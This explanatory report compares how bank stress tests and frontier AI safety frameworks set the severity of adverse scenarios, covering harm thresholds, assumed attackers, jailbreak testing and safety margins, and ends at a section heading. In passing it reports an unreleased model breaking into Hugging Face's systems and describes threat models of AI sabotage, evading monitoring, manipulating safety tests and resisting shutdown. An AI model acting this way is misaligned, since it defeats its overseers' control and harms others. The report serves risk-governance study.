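# How severe the adverse scenarios in frontier AI safety frameworks should be

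## What an adverse scenario is and where its severity is set

An adverse scenario is a specified bad case used to test whether a bank, an AI model or a safeguard would hold up. Bank supervisors describe a recession, with unemployment at 10 percent and share prices down by more than half. AI developers describe misuse or malfunction, such as a few people with science degrees trying to make a pathogen with a chatbot's help, or an AI system used inside a company sabotaging the training of its successor. A scenario's severity is how bad its assumed conditions are. The choice of severity determines much of the test's result, because a model that looks safe against a clumsy attacker may look dangerous against a patient one.

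AI developers make this choice in frontier AI safety frameworks, their published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023, and sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research center on AI governance, names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that rest partly on them.

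### From threat model to decision

A developer starts with a threat model, an account of who or what causes a harm, the steps involved, and where an AI model helps. The most common threat models in METR's comparison concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself. The developer then uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it will treat a model as dangerous unless it adds safeguards. Many thresholds are based on uplift, which is how much the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools that person had before.

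Testers then give the model questions and tasks, and sometimes run trials in which people attempt parts of the work with and without its help. Trying to bring out the most the model can do is called elicitation. Without enough of it, a dangerous model can look harmless. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer needs safeguards, which are measures to prevent, detect or limit harm. Examples include training the model to refuse, monitoring its users, and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is called residual risk. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company estimates how likely severe harm is given its safeguards, and does not deploy a model at its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced this risk.

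The first version of Anthropic's policy, as GovAI recounts, set required protections for each level of capability, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still links threats to thresholds and thresholds to safeguards, but the commitment is weaker. It separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry because, Anthropic argues, a lone pause could leave the least careful developers to set the pace.

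OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows the steps in use. It reports early test results for Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI had not shown that Astra met this threshold, but concluded that it could not rule it out. It therefore tightened security, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet the new controls.

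### What a bank stress test does

In a bank stress test, the supervisor writes a hypothetical recession, projects what each bank would lose in it, and compares the capital left over with a required minimum. Capital here means the owners' money in the bank, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. In the Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), unemployment rises from 4.5 to 10 percent, share prices fall by about 58 percent and house prices fall by 30 percent. The Federal Reserve stresses that this recession is not a forecast. In the results it published in June, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 large banks would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their main capital ratio, which is the best-quality capital as a share of assets weighted by risk, would fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, against a minimum of 4.5 percent.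 The legal scholar Judge explains in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that a bank that falls short usually has to build up capital by holding back dividends and share buybacks.

A small loss does not prove that the scenario was mild. The 1.6-point fall in the 2026 test was smaller than in any test from 2020 to 2025, yet share prices, commercial property and corporate bonds all fared worse than in the 2025 scenario. The Federal Reserve attributes much of the difference in results to higher lending income, because banks had earned more in 2025 and interest rates fell less in the 2026 scenario. The two tests also covered different numbers of banks, and the 2026 scenario was not harsher in every respect, since output shrank by 4.6 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the 2025 scenario. *A framework to assess the severity of adverse scenarios in EU-wide stress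 tests* (Figueres, Montero Prieto and colleagues, European Central Bank, 2025) treats severity separately from bank losses because a small loss can follow a severe scenario. Similarly, when the imagined attackers in an AI scenario fail, the model may be harmless, the safeguards may be strong, or the test may have been easy.

### Why "severe but plausible" gives no number

A scenario's plausibility is the likelihood, given what is known, of conditions at least as bad as those it describes. Plausibility can change while severity stays the same. Unemployment of 10 percent is just as bad in any year, but it is more plausible when households are deep in debt. Likewise, an attack that blacks out a city is more plausible if ten thousand groups could mount it than if only ten could, but the damage is the same.

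*Stress testing* (2026), guidance from the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, calls for scenarios that are "sufficiently severe but plausible" and attaches no probability to the phrase. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses similar words for tests of whether firms can keep running through a disruption, and leaves the firms to identify the scenarios. The phrase excludes trivial and fantastic scenarios, but it still covers events that might come once in ten years and events that might come once in five hundred. A bank ready for a ten-year event could fail in a five-hundred-year one.

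In European stress tests, the same adverse scenario can be severe by one measure and less severe by another. Dallari and Gattini (2026), in *How severe are European regulatory stress test scenarios*, compared a decade of official scenarios with the range of growth outcomes that their models gave at the time. The scenarios lay below the 10th percentile in every round except 2021 and 2023. But Figueres and colleagues found that the 2023 scenario was among the harshest when measured against past recessions. Both results can hold because the first measures severity against the risks present when supervisors wrote the scenario, and the second against history. Anyone setting a numerical level of severity has to choose between these measures first, and then decide how unlikely a disaster can be and still be worth preparing for.

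### The four settings in an AI framework

A financial supervisor can specify a recession scenario in a table of figures, but an AI framework sets severity in four different places. A reader who looks at only one of them can misjudge how severe the scenario is overall.

The first place a framework sets severity is its harm threshold, the amount of death, injury or damage at which a risk counts as severe or catastrophic. For novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic looks for consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A higher threshold excludes smaller disasters from the analysis.

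Next, the developer assumes an attacker with a certain skill, budget and number of helpers. For those same weapons, Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs. If the danger is the AI system itself, the developer instead assumes how much access the system has and how well it could hide its misbehavior.

Severity also depends on how much effort testers put into attacking the safeguards. They look for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Searching for a year is a more severe scenario than searching for an afternoon.

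The safety margin comes last. It is the distance a developer keeps between a test result and the threshold to allow for error and for progress between tests. Some developers create this margin with an alert threshold, a lower level of ability that triggers closer assessment. OpenAI's handling of Astra had a similar effect, because the company acted on a result it could not yet interpret with confidence.

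An invented case shows how much each setting affects the outcome. A developer wants to release a model and worries that a small team might use it to break into electricity suppliers' networks and shut them down. The developer counts damage of $1 billion or more as severe, which would take an attack on several suppliers at once. It assumes the team consists of four self-taught programmers. Its testers spend 20 hours trying to get past the model's refusals, and it then uses trials on mock networks to estimate the team's chance of success with and without the model. It will release the model if the uplift (the increase in that chance) is under 10 percentage points, and it keeps no safety margin. The first row of the table gives the outcome for these settings. Each later row changes one setting and keeps the others as they are in the first row.

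| What changes | Chance without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 10 points | Release |
| Harm counts from $200 million | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 10 points | Hold |
| An experienced grid engineer joins the team | 4% | 19% | 15 points | 10 points | Hold |
| A state's hacking unit replaces the team | 70% | 74% | 4 points | 10 points | Release |
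| Testers attack the safeguards for 400 hours | 1% | 17% | 16 points | 10 points | Hold |
| The developer keeps a margin of 6 points | 1% | 6% | 5 points | 4 points | Hold |

The model is the same in every row. With the lower harm threshold, an attack on one supplier is large enough to count, and that is an easier crime. In 400 hours the testers find a reliable way around the refusals, which gives the team the model's full help. The margin changes the point at which the developer acts but leaves the measurements the same.

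In the row with the state unit, a stronger attacker led to a more lenient verdict, because professionals who would probably succeed anyway gain little from the model. Uplift tends to be largest for people who would fail alone but can use good advice, so a developer that wants a demanding capability test has to look for that group instead of assuming the most capable attacker. For attacks on safeguards, however, a stronger attacker is always the harsher assumption, because extra skill and time can only reveal more weaknesses.

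A strict choice in one setting can also hide a lax one in another. The 20-hour test understated the uplift by 11 points, so a developer could add a margin to its result that looks generous and still be far from the true uplift.

### Where the comparison with banks is weak

The Federal Reserve describes its recession scenario with 28 economic variables and publishes their past values, so anyone can compare the scenario with the long record of real recessions. AI developers have no such record of AI-assisted catastrophes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also reports a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technical change. Nobody can place an imagined team of attackers at the 10th percentile, as Dallari and Gattini do with a fall in output.

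The gap is narrower than it looks, because a long record can mislead. According to Toronto Centre's *Supervision of Stress Testing by Financial Institutions* (2024), most banks' risk models relied on historical relationships before the 2008 crisis. After years of calm, those data showed little sign of severe shocks. The new financial products at the center of the crisis were riskier than past data could show. Some boards and managers were also presented with extreme scenarios but dismissed them as implausible, which fits optimism bias, the systematic tendency to expect better outcomes than occur.

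The Basel Committee of bank supervisors accepts invented scenarios when the historical data contain no severe crisis. It also recommends the reverse stress test, which starts from failure and works back to the conditions that would produce it. Google DeepMind already does something close to a reverse stress test. It traces the main foreseeable paths to a severe harm and then, in the passage that METR quotes, sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need to follow them.

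Adversaries are a harder problem for the comparison with finance. Attackers probe a safeguard, learn from each refusal and pass on what works, whereas a recession does not target the weakest bank or adapt when supervisors raise capital requirements. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard against small teams but gives no guarantee, citing "continually adaptive attackers". It makes the same reservation about misaligned AI systems, which may become better at detecting and manipulating tests and so could help to produce a reassuring result. Finance has some strategic behavior too. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, depositors spread their fears on social media and withdrew money much faster than the standard liquidity rule assumed, according to the Toronto Centre. But they were reacting to a known weakness, whereas an attacker looks for one that nobody has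 found. A low rate of past attacks is therefore poor evidence about a new model, and a safeguard that passes a test may fail three months later even if it has not changed.

Banks also measure losses and capital in the same unit, money, so subtracting one from the other shows whether a bank has enough capital, and a bank that falls short can raise more. An AI developer has no common unit for its evidence, which consists of success rates from trials, a count of hours spent on jailbreaks and expert opinion about how many people might die. It also has nothing like capital to offset those deaths, and its staff have to judge whether the remaining chance of them is tolerable.

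## How severe the scenarios in current AI frameworks and laws are

AI laws and frameworks disagree widely about how large a disaster has to be to count. Measured in deaths, the highest harm threshold in use is roughly 100,000 times the lowest. Developers agree more about who might cause the disaster, at least for biological weapons, but they say almost nothing about how likely it can become before they have to act.

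### Harm thresholds

California's SB 53 sets the lowest harm threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, but later amended it to match California's figures. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

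The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains no such figure. It relies on the Act's concept of systemic risk, which could include risks that would cause no deaths. A systemic risk is one from the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

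OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI describes this as a deliberately high bar and leaves smaller harms to its other safety work. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sets a threshold much closer to California's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes xAI's threshold as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism.

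| Document | People | Money | Multiple of California's figure for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | 1 |
| xAI | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | 2 |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | About 40 to 200 |
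| Anthropic, policy v3.4, novel weapons only | Consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | No figure | About 140,000 or more |
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

The multiple for Anthropic uses the roughly seven million COVID-19 deaths that governments have reported to the World Health Organization. Estimates based on excess deaths are at least twice as high. OpenAI's threshold is about 100 times California's in the number of people harmed and between 100 and 1,000 times in financial damage. A pandemic is roughly 1,000 times more severe than OpenAI's threshold.

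These figures serve different purposes, so the disagreement is smaller than the gap between them suggests. California's figure determines which risks a developer has to address in its published framework. The COVID-19 comparison describes the weapons in one row of Anthropic's table of capability thresholds. Anthropic gives no number for the policy as a whole. It says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and gives existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. It deals with statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

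The wording of a threshold can matter as much as its number. Suppose 2,000 fraudsters each use a model to steal $1 million. Their total of $2 billion is twice California's threshold, but that threshold applies to a single incident, and the thefts probably wouldn't count as one. OpenAI's framework might not track this danger either, because it requires harm that people feel at once or cannot feasibly remedy. But Stelling and colleagues report that Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams.

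### From a harm to a capability level

Testers cannot measure harms such as deaths before they happen, so developers translate each harm into capabilities that a model either has or lacks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which applies to Google DeepMind's models, calls these "Critical Capability Levels". Each level is the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to follow one of the main foreseeable paths to severe harm.

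Suppose a path to a chemical attack has four steps, and the imagined attackers can manage two alone. The minimal set is then reliable help with the other two. If the attackers were trained chemists who needed help with only one step, a less capable model would be enough, so the level would be lower. The method is cautious in that it sets the level where the easiest known path becomes possible. But if there is an easier path that nobody foresaw, the level will be too high, and developers do little to look for one. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks they examined between 0 and 10 percent on their processes for identifying new kinds of risk.

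In April 2026 Google added a threshold below its critical levels, the "Tracked Capability Level", for risks that are significant but less than severe. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the tracked and critical levels assume the same attackers but differ in the resulting harm. A model that reaches either level needs a residual risk assessment, but only a critical level also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The definitions of the levels don't quantify "significant" or "severe", so the boundary between them is a matter of judgment.

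Google's other tracked level concerns a model's stealth and its awareness of its own situation. A model reaches this level when it can discover enough about its deployment, and get around enough basic oversight, that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. In an earlier version of the framework, Google called the misalignment levels exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk. The new version has such criteria, but they depend on whether Google judges the residual risk acceptable.

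OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, differ in how new the danger is. A High model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. A Critical model creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In biology, High means meaningful help for a novice creating a known threat. Critical means the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of a biological threat without human intervention. OpenAI says such a new threat could cause millions of deaths, which is the scale of Anthropic's COVID-19 comparison and about a thousand times OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

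OpenAI tracks a danger with these levels only if it meets five criteria. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to bring about in the same way with the tools of about 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. "Plausible" means that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This is a low bar because the pathway doesn't have to be likely, so one with a one-in-a-million chance of leading to severe harm would pass.

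The requirement that a danger be measurable excludes more scenarios. OpenAI puts a model's ability to survive, copy itself and resist shutdown in a separate research category, partly because it considers the threat models immature. This may be a sensible way to direct testing, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can measure it. But it also means a scenario can be left off the main list for a reason unrelated to its severity.

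Anthropic and OpenAI do give numbers for one danger, the automation of AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the earlier rate, and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the change. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A threefold acceleration driven largely by automation would therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but be too slow to meet OpenAI's speed criterion. Google gives no number and says that progress must accelerate "substantially" from historical rates.

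Developers can be more exact here because they can watch their own research speed up. Google also says that outsiders may try much harder than its testers to bring out a model's ability to help with weapons, but it does not expect them to put much more effort into AI research than it does.

### OpenAI's two frameworks and the missing rewrite

OpenAI applies two different harm thresholds to the same models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its obligations in California and the EU, covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from one incident. For harm to people, the framework's summary mentions only deaths, while the California statute also counts serious injuries. The framework sorts models into three tiers of danger.

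A lower harm threshold should lead to lower capability thresholds, because a model presumably needs less ability to help kill 50 people than to help kill thousands. But for cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers repeat the High and Critical levels of the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. Perhaps those levels were already low enough to cover the smaller disasters. High does cover known biological and chemical threats, many of which would kill far fewer than thousands. Or the number of deaths may have had little influence on where OpenAI set the levels.

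OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and the current one in April 2025. In August 2026 it told reporters that it was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The title refers to an incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promises to "evolve" the framework so that it brings together safeguards for training and deployment, but gives no date. No rewritten version appears to have come out by early December 2026.

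Two weeks after announcing the revision, OpenAI published *Path to Astra* (2026), which concluded that its model Astra met the existing Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company had previously been unable to rule this out. Among other results, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model two days after publishing this conclusion, and its *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

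The framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but it did not specify them in advance. *Path to Astra* sets out two scenarios that the safeguards have to cover. In one, malicious users try to use the model to attack well-protected systems. In the other, the model takes harmful, unauthorized actions without a malicious user being involved, either inside OpenAI or after release. Both scenarios are reasonable, but OpenAI settled on them when it already had the model and wanted to release it. A framework is supposed to prevent this by making the hard choices early.

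### What the EU Code requires

The EU Code regulates the form of a developer's scenarios more closely than their severity. It names four risks every signatory must consider: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer must write scenarios for each risk, but decides how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It must then model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity.

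The Code also requires the developer to define risk tiers for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, although the developer may add risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, so that the developer does not run out of thresholds as its models improve. If tiers do not suit a risk, the developer may define other criteria, but it must include a safety margin in either case. These rules do not require developers to assume equally severe conditions. One could plan for an attack on a single hospital and another for an attack on a national grid, and both could describe their scenarios as appropriate.

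The OpenAI document shows that the Code has widened the range of scenarios without yet making the new ones precise. It covers harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not track. It also has three tiers for loss of control. In the lowest, a model deceives people only in narrow situations after heavy prompting. In the highest, a model is so stealthy that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of this work exploratory, and for manipulation it expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

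The top tier for cyberattacks uses the same words as the Critical level, which Astra has reached. If OpenAI keeps only three tiers, it will have none above Astra. To meet the Code's rule about an unreached tier, it would have to add a fourth or adopt another kind of criterion.

### Who the developers imagine as the attacker

For biological weapons, all three leading developers' scenarios start with people of modest skill or resources, which suits a test of uplift. Each developer compares what those people could do with the model to what they could do without modern AI, but the three use different baselines.

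| Developer | Attacker at the lower level | Attacker at the higher level | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as undergraduate science degrees | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs | AI models of 2023 (higher level) |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | An expert, or no human at all | Tools of 2021 (lower level) |
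| Google | Actors with low to medium resources | The same actors, causing greater harm | No generative AI |

A fixed baseline of 2021 or 2023 is stricter than one that moves with each release, because all the danger added since that year counts. If a developer instead compared each new model with the best one already available to the public, every model might add only a little, and these small steps could add up to a large increase in danger that no single test would show. Some developers are less strict when they decide whether to accept a risk, because they then consider what competitors' models already offer.

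Anthropic explains its choice of attacker in more detail than the others. In the scenario for its higher level, a team has money and trained scientists but would normally have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists to design and use a new weapon. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace that specialist. Anthropic says it focuses on teams that would be realistic for real-world threat actors. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, is a precedent for such a team, since it was wealthy and had members with graduate training in science.

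This attacker has changed over time. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026, it revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". A private team is weaker than a state, but changing the attacker from a state to a private team doesn't necessarily make the test more lenient. A private team may gain more from a model that replaces a specialist, because a state can often recruit one.

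The cyberattack scenarios specify the attacker less precisely. Google's critical level requires "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks but doesn't specify who receives it. OpenAI's High level is similar, although the company's Frontier Governance Framework adds that the uplift goes to small organizations. At OpenAI's Critical level, the model works without human help, so the user's skill hardly matters.

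Developers make a separate assumption about who might steal a model's weights. Google recommends moderately strong security for models at its critical level for weapons, partly because it considers the people who would gain most from these models unlikely to be able to steal the weights. That reasoning is incomplete, since a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell or leak them to people who could not have stolen them. Google does acknowledge that a leak could be highly damaging, and its recommended security includes measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

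Anthropic's assumptions about theft and misuse become harsher as models become more capable. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its main security standard had to protect against. For models that could automate AI research, its 2026 policy recommends protection against top-tier states and against malicious employees with the highest access, including the chief executive. However, this is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow if other developers don't.

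The attacker can also be the AI system itself. For this scenario, Anthropic imagines a system that people rely on heavily, with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. The company asks what such a system could do if something directed it toward sabotage, "either deliberately or inadvertently". Anthropic therefore assumes a bad motive when it sets the threshold, and uses evidence that the model is unlikely to deceive or sabotage later, when it argues that the remaining risk is low. This order is more demanding than the reverse, because a developer that began with the model's apparent good behavior might never examine what the model could do.

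### What the frameworks leave unspecified

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit their developers to. They graded the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them and governing the process. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, giving firm promises more credit than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial scores in each area, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

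Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33 percent. Google DeepMind's scored 20 percent and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A framework that matched the best score any framework got on each criterion would reach only 54 percent.

Risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept, was among the lowest-scoring subjects. A full statement of it includes both an amount of harm and a probability. Meta scored highest with 22 percent, followed by OpenAI with 16 and xAI with 13, while almost all the others scored below 10. Several companies described the outcomes they wanted to prevent, and a few attached numbers to them, but none combined the harm with a probability or documented how it had arrived at its tolerance.

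Companies scored somewhat better on their choice of scenarios. Meta scored 41 percent for its risk modeling because it describes a threat scenario for each catastrophic outcome. In one, a model carries out an entire attack on a well-defended corporate network, breaking in and then stealing its secrets or holding it to ransom. xAI scored 31 percent and was the only company to publish a weapons scenario as concrete steps. The other ten scored between 4 and 29 percent. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios, so readers cannot tell whether the companies chose the most severe scenarios, the most likely or the easiest to test.

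The grades reflect what the documents contain and are a poor guide to how safe the companies are. A company could score well for stating a threshold that was far too high, or badly because it did not publish its sound practices. The researchers also had to judge how specific each passage was, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy and Google DeepMind's addition of the tracked levels. But its finding about risk tolerance remains largely relevant, because Anthropic's new policy still has no general harm figure and Google's new levels rely on "significant" and "severe" without numbers.

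The study also scored companies on how well they explain their methods for bringing out a model's full abilities in testing. OpenAI scored 90 percent, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75 percent without giving specific quantities, and five companies scored zero. Companies were even less specific about how strong safeguards should be, and none set a measurable target such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, but it also did not say what score would have been too low for release.

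Most frameworks also treat conditions outside the model as fixed. Ten of the 12 scored 10 percent or less for tracking changes in these conditions, such as the skill of attackers or the falling cost of getting the most out of a model. A scenario with a realistic team of attackers in 2025 may be too mild by 2027 if it isn't updated.

The harm thresholds are hard to compare because they don't include probabilities. Google comes closest by referring to additional "expected harm", which normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, but it gives no figure for either. Suppose developer A accepts a one in ten chance each year of an attack that kills 50 people, an average of 5 deaths a year. Developer B accepts a one in 100,000 chance each year of a pandemic that kills seven million, an average of 70 deaths a year. If B accepted only a one in ten million chance, its average would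 fall to 0.7 and it would be stricter than A by this measure, even though its harm threshold hadn't changed.

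## How bank supervisors set the severity of a stress scenario

The Federal Reserve has a written method for deciding how severe its recession scenario should be, though it doesn't assign the scenario a probability. It first uses a published rule to set how far unemployment rises in the scenario, then works out how far house prices, share prices and interest rates should move. Anyone with current economic data can predict much of the scenario and see when the Fed departs from its rule. European and British supervisors rely more on judgment about which risks are building up.

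### The unemployment guide

The Federal Reserve's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) gives a rule for unemployment, which the Fed calls a guide because it leaves some room for discretion. In the scenario, unemployment rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, typically about 4. If that leaves the rate below 10 percent, the scenario usually raises it to 10 percent.

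Unemployment was 4.5 percent at the end of 2025. The usual rise of 3 to 5 points would have produced a peak of 7.5 to 9.5 percent, below the 10 percent floor. The Federal Reserve therefore set the peak of the 2026 scenario at 10 percent, a rise of 5.5 points. If unemployment had started at 7 percent, the usual rise would have produced a peak of 10 to 12 percent, and the floor would have made no difference.

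| Unemployment at the start | After a rise of 3 to 5 points | Peak with the 10% floor | Size of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 6.5% to 8.5% | 10% | 6.5 points |
| 4.5% | 7.5% to 9.5% | 10% | 5.5 points |
| 6% | 9% to 11% | 10% to 11% | 4 to 5 points |
| 7% | 10% to 12% | 10% to 12% | 3 to 5 points |
| 9% | 12% to 14% | 12% to 14% | 3 to 5 points |

The scenario's recession is steeper when unemployment starts lower. To see why supervisors want this, suppose the rise in unemployment were always 4 points. In a boom with unemployment at 3.5 percent, the scenario would peak at a mild 7.5 percent, and banks could pass the test while paying out spare capital to shareholders. In a slump with unemployment at 9 percent, it would peak at 13 percent, and banks would need more capital just as their losses mounted and few investors wanted their shares. Many would cut lending instead, which would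 deepen the slump. Economists call a rule with this effect procyclical. The floor counters the effect by making banks hold more capital in good times, when they can raise it cheaply.

The floor does not make the test easier in a slump, so the Federal Reserve added a provision in 2019 that can. It may now choose a rise of less than 4 points if unemployment is high but the labor market is improving, and if banks have taken or are taking the losses from the earlier job cuts. Those losses matter because a loan that a bank has written off cannot default again. The Federal Reserve also considered a stricter guide, under which unemployment would rise by 4 points or to 11 percent, whichever was higher. Starting from 4.5 percent, unemployment would have risen by 6.5 points.

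Unemployment can rise above the floor. It averaged 13 percent in the second quarter of 2020, according to historical data that the Federal Reserve publishes with the scenario. But house prices rose in that quarter and share prices regained most of their losses, so high unemployment alone does not make a scenario severe for banks. Low unemployment is also an imperfect sign of good times, because risky lending can build up at any unemployment rate.

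### House prices, share prices and the rest

For house prices, the Federal Reserve looks at the ratio of prices to disposable income per person. In the scenario, this ratio falls by 25 percent or to its low point after the 2007–2009 crisis, whichever fall is larger. Suppose that low point is 100. If the ratio is 150 today, it falls by a third. If it is 110, a fall to 100 would be only 9 percent, so the 25 percent minimum applies and the ratio ends at 82.5, which would be lower than at any time since 1976.

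One commenter objected that the guide could impose a steep fall in house prices just after a housing slump. The Federal Reserve kept the minimum fall so that the test would include some stress even when prices were already depressed, as in 2012. It also considered comparing house prices with rents, but that ratio has gradually risen over the decades, so a supervisor would have to estimate the trend before judging whether prices were high. The ratio of house prices to income appears to have no trend.

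Until recently, only unemployment and house prices had numerical guides. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed more guides, and the 2026 scenario already followed guides for seven other US variables. The Federal Reserve (2026) finalized its changes to the stress test on September 30.

The Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments and Summary of Changes* (2026) sets out a formula as the new guide for share prices. The scenario's fall in share prices is 50 percent, plus half of their percentage rise over the previous 12 months, or minus half of their percentage fall. The adjustment cannot exceed 10 percentage points in either direction. Prices rose by 16 percent in 2025, so the scenario has a fall of 50 + 8 = 58 percent. After a year in which prices had dropped by 20 percent, the fall would be 40 percent. The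 formula makes the test harsher after a boom, but it counts only the most recent year. Share prices had risen by about 41 percent over two years, but only the rise in 2025 affected the scenario.

Other guides give a range from which the Federal Reserve chooses a value. In the scenario, commercial property prices may fall by 30 to 45 percent, and the gap between mortgage rates and the yield on 10-year government bonds may widen by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. The Federal Reserve aimed near the upper third of these ranges, partly because asset prices were high, and chose 39 percent and 1.3 points. If it had aimed for the lower third, the figures would have been about 35 percent and 1 point. Either choice complies with the guides, so a written rule narrows the supervisor's discretion without removing it.

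A small economic model then fills in the variables that must be consistent with unemployment. It uses versions of three textbook relationships. Okun's law links higher unemployment to lower output, the Phillips curve links it to lower inflation, and the Taylor rule sets short-term interest rates based on inflation and economic slack. When unemployment peaks at 10 percent, output in the model shrinks by 4.6 percent, inflation falls from 2.8 to 1 percent, and the three-month interest rate falls from 3.7 to 0.1 percent. Without this step, a scenario could combine a deep recession with a boom in household income.

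Changing the model can change a scenario's severity even when the main assumption stays the same. Unemployment peaked at 10 percent in both the 2025 and 2026 scenarios. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.9 points and output shrank by 7.8 percent. In the 2026 scenario, the rise in unemployment was only 7 percent smaller, but the loss of output was 41 percent smaller. The Federal Reserve attributes the difference to the new model and to starting conditions, though the starting rate of unemployment can explain only a little of it.

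### The 2026 scenario and the 2007–2009 crisis

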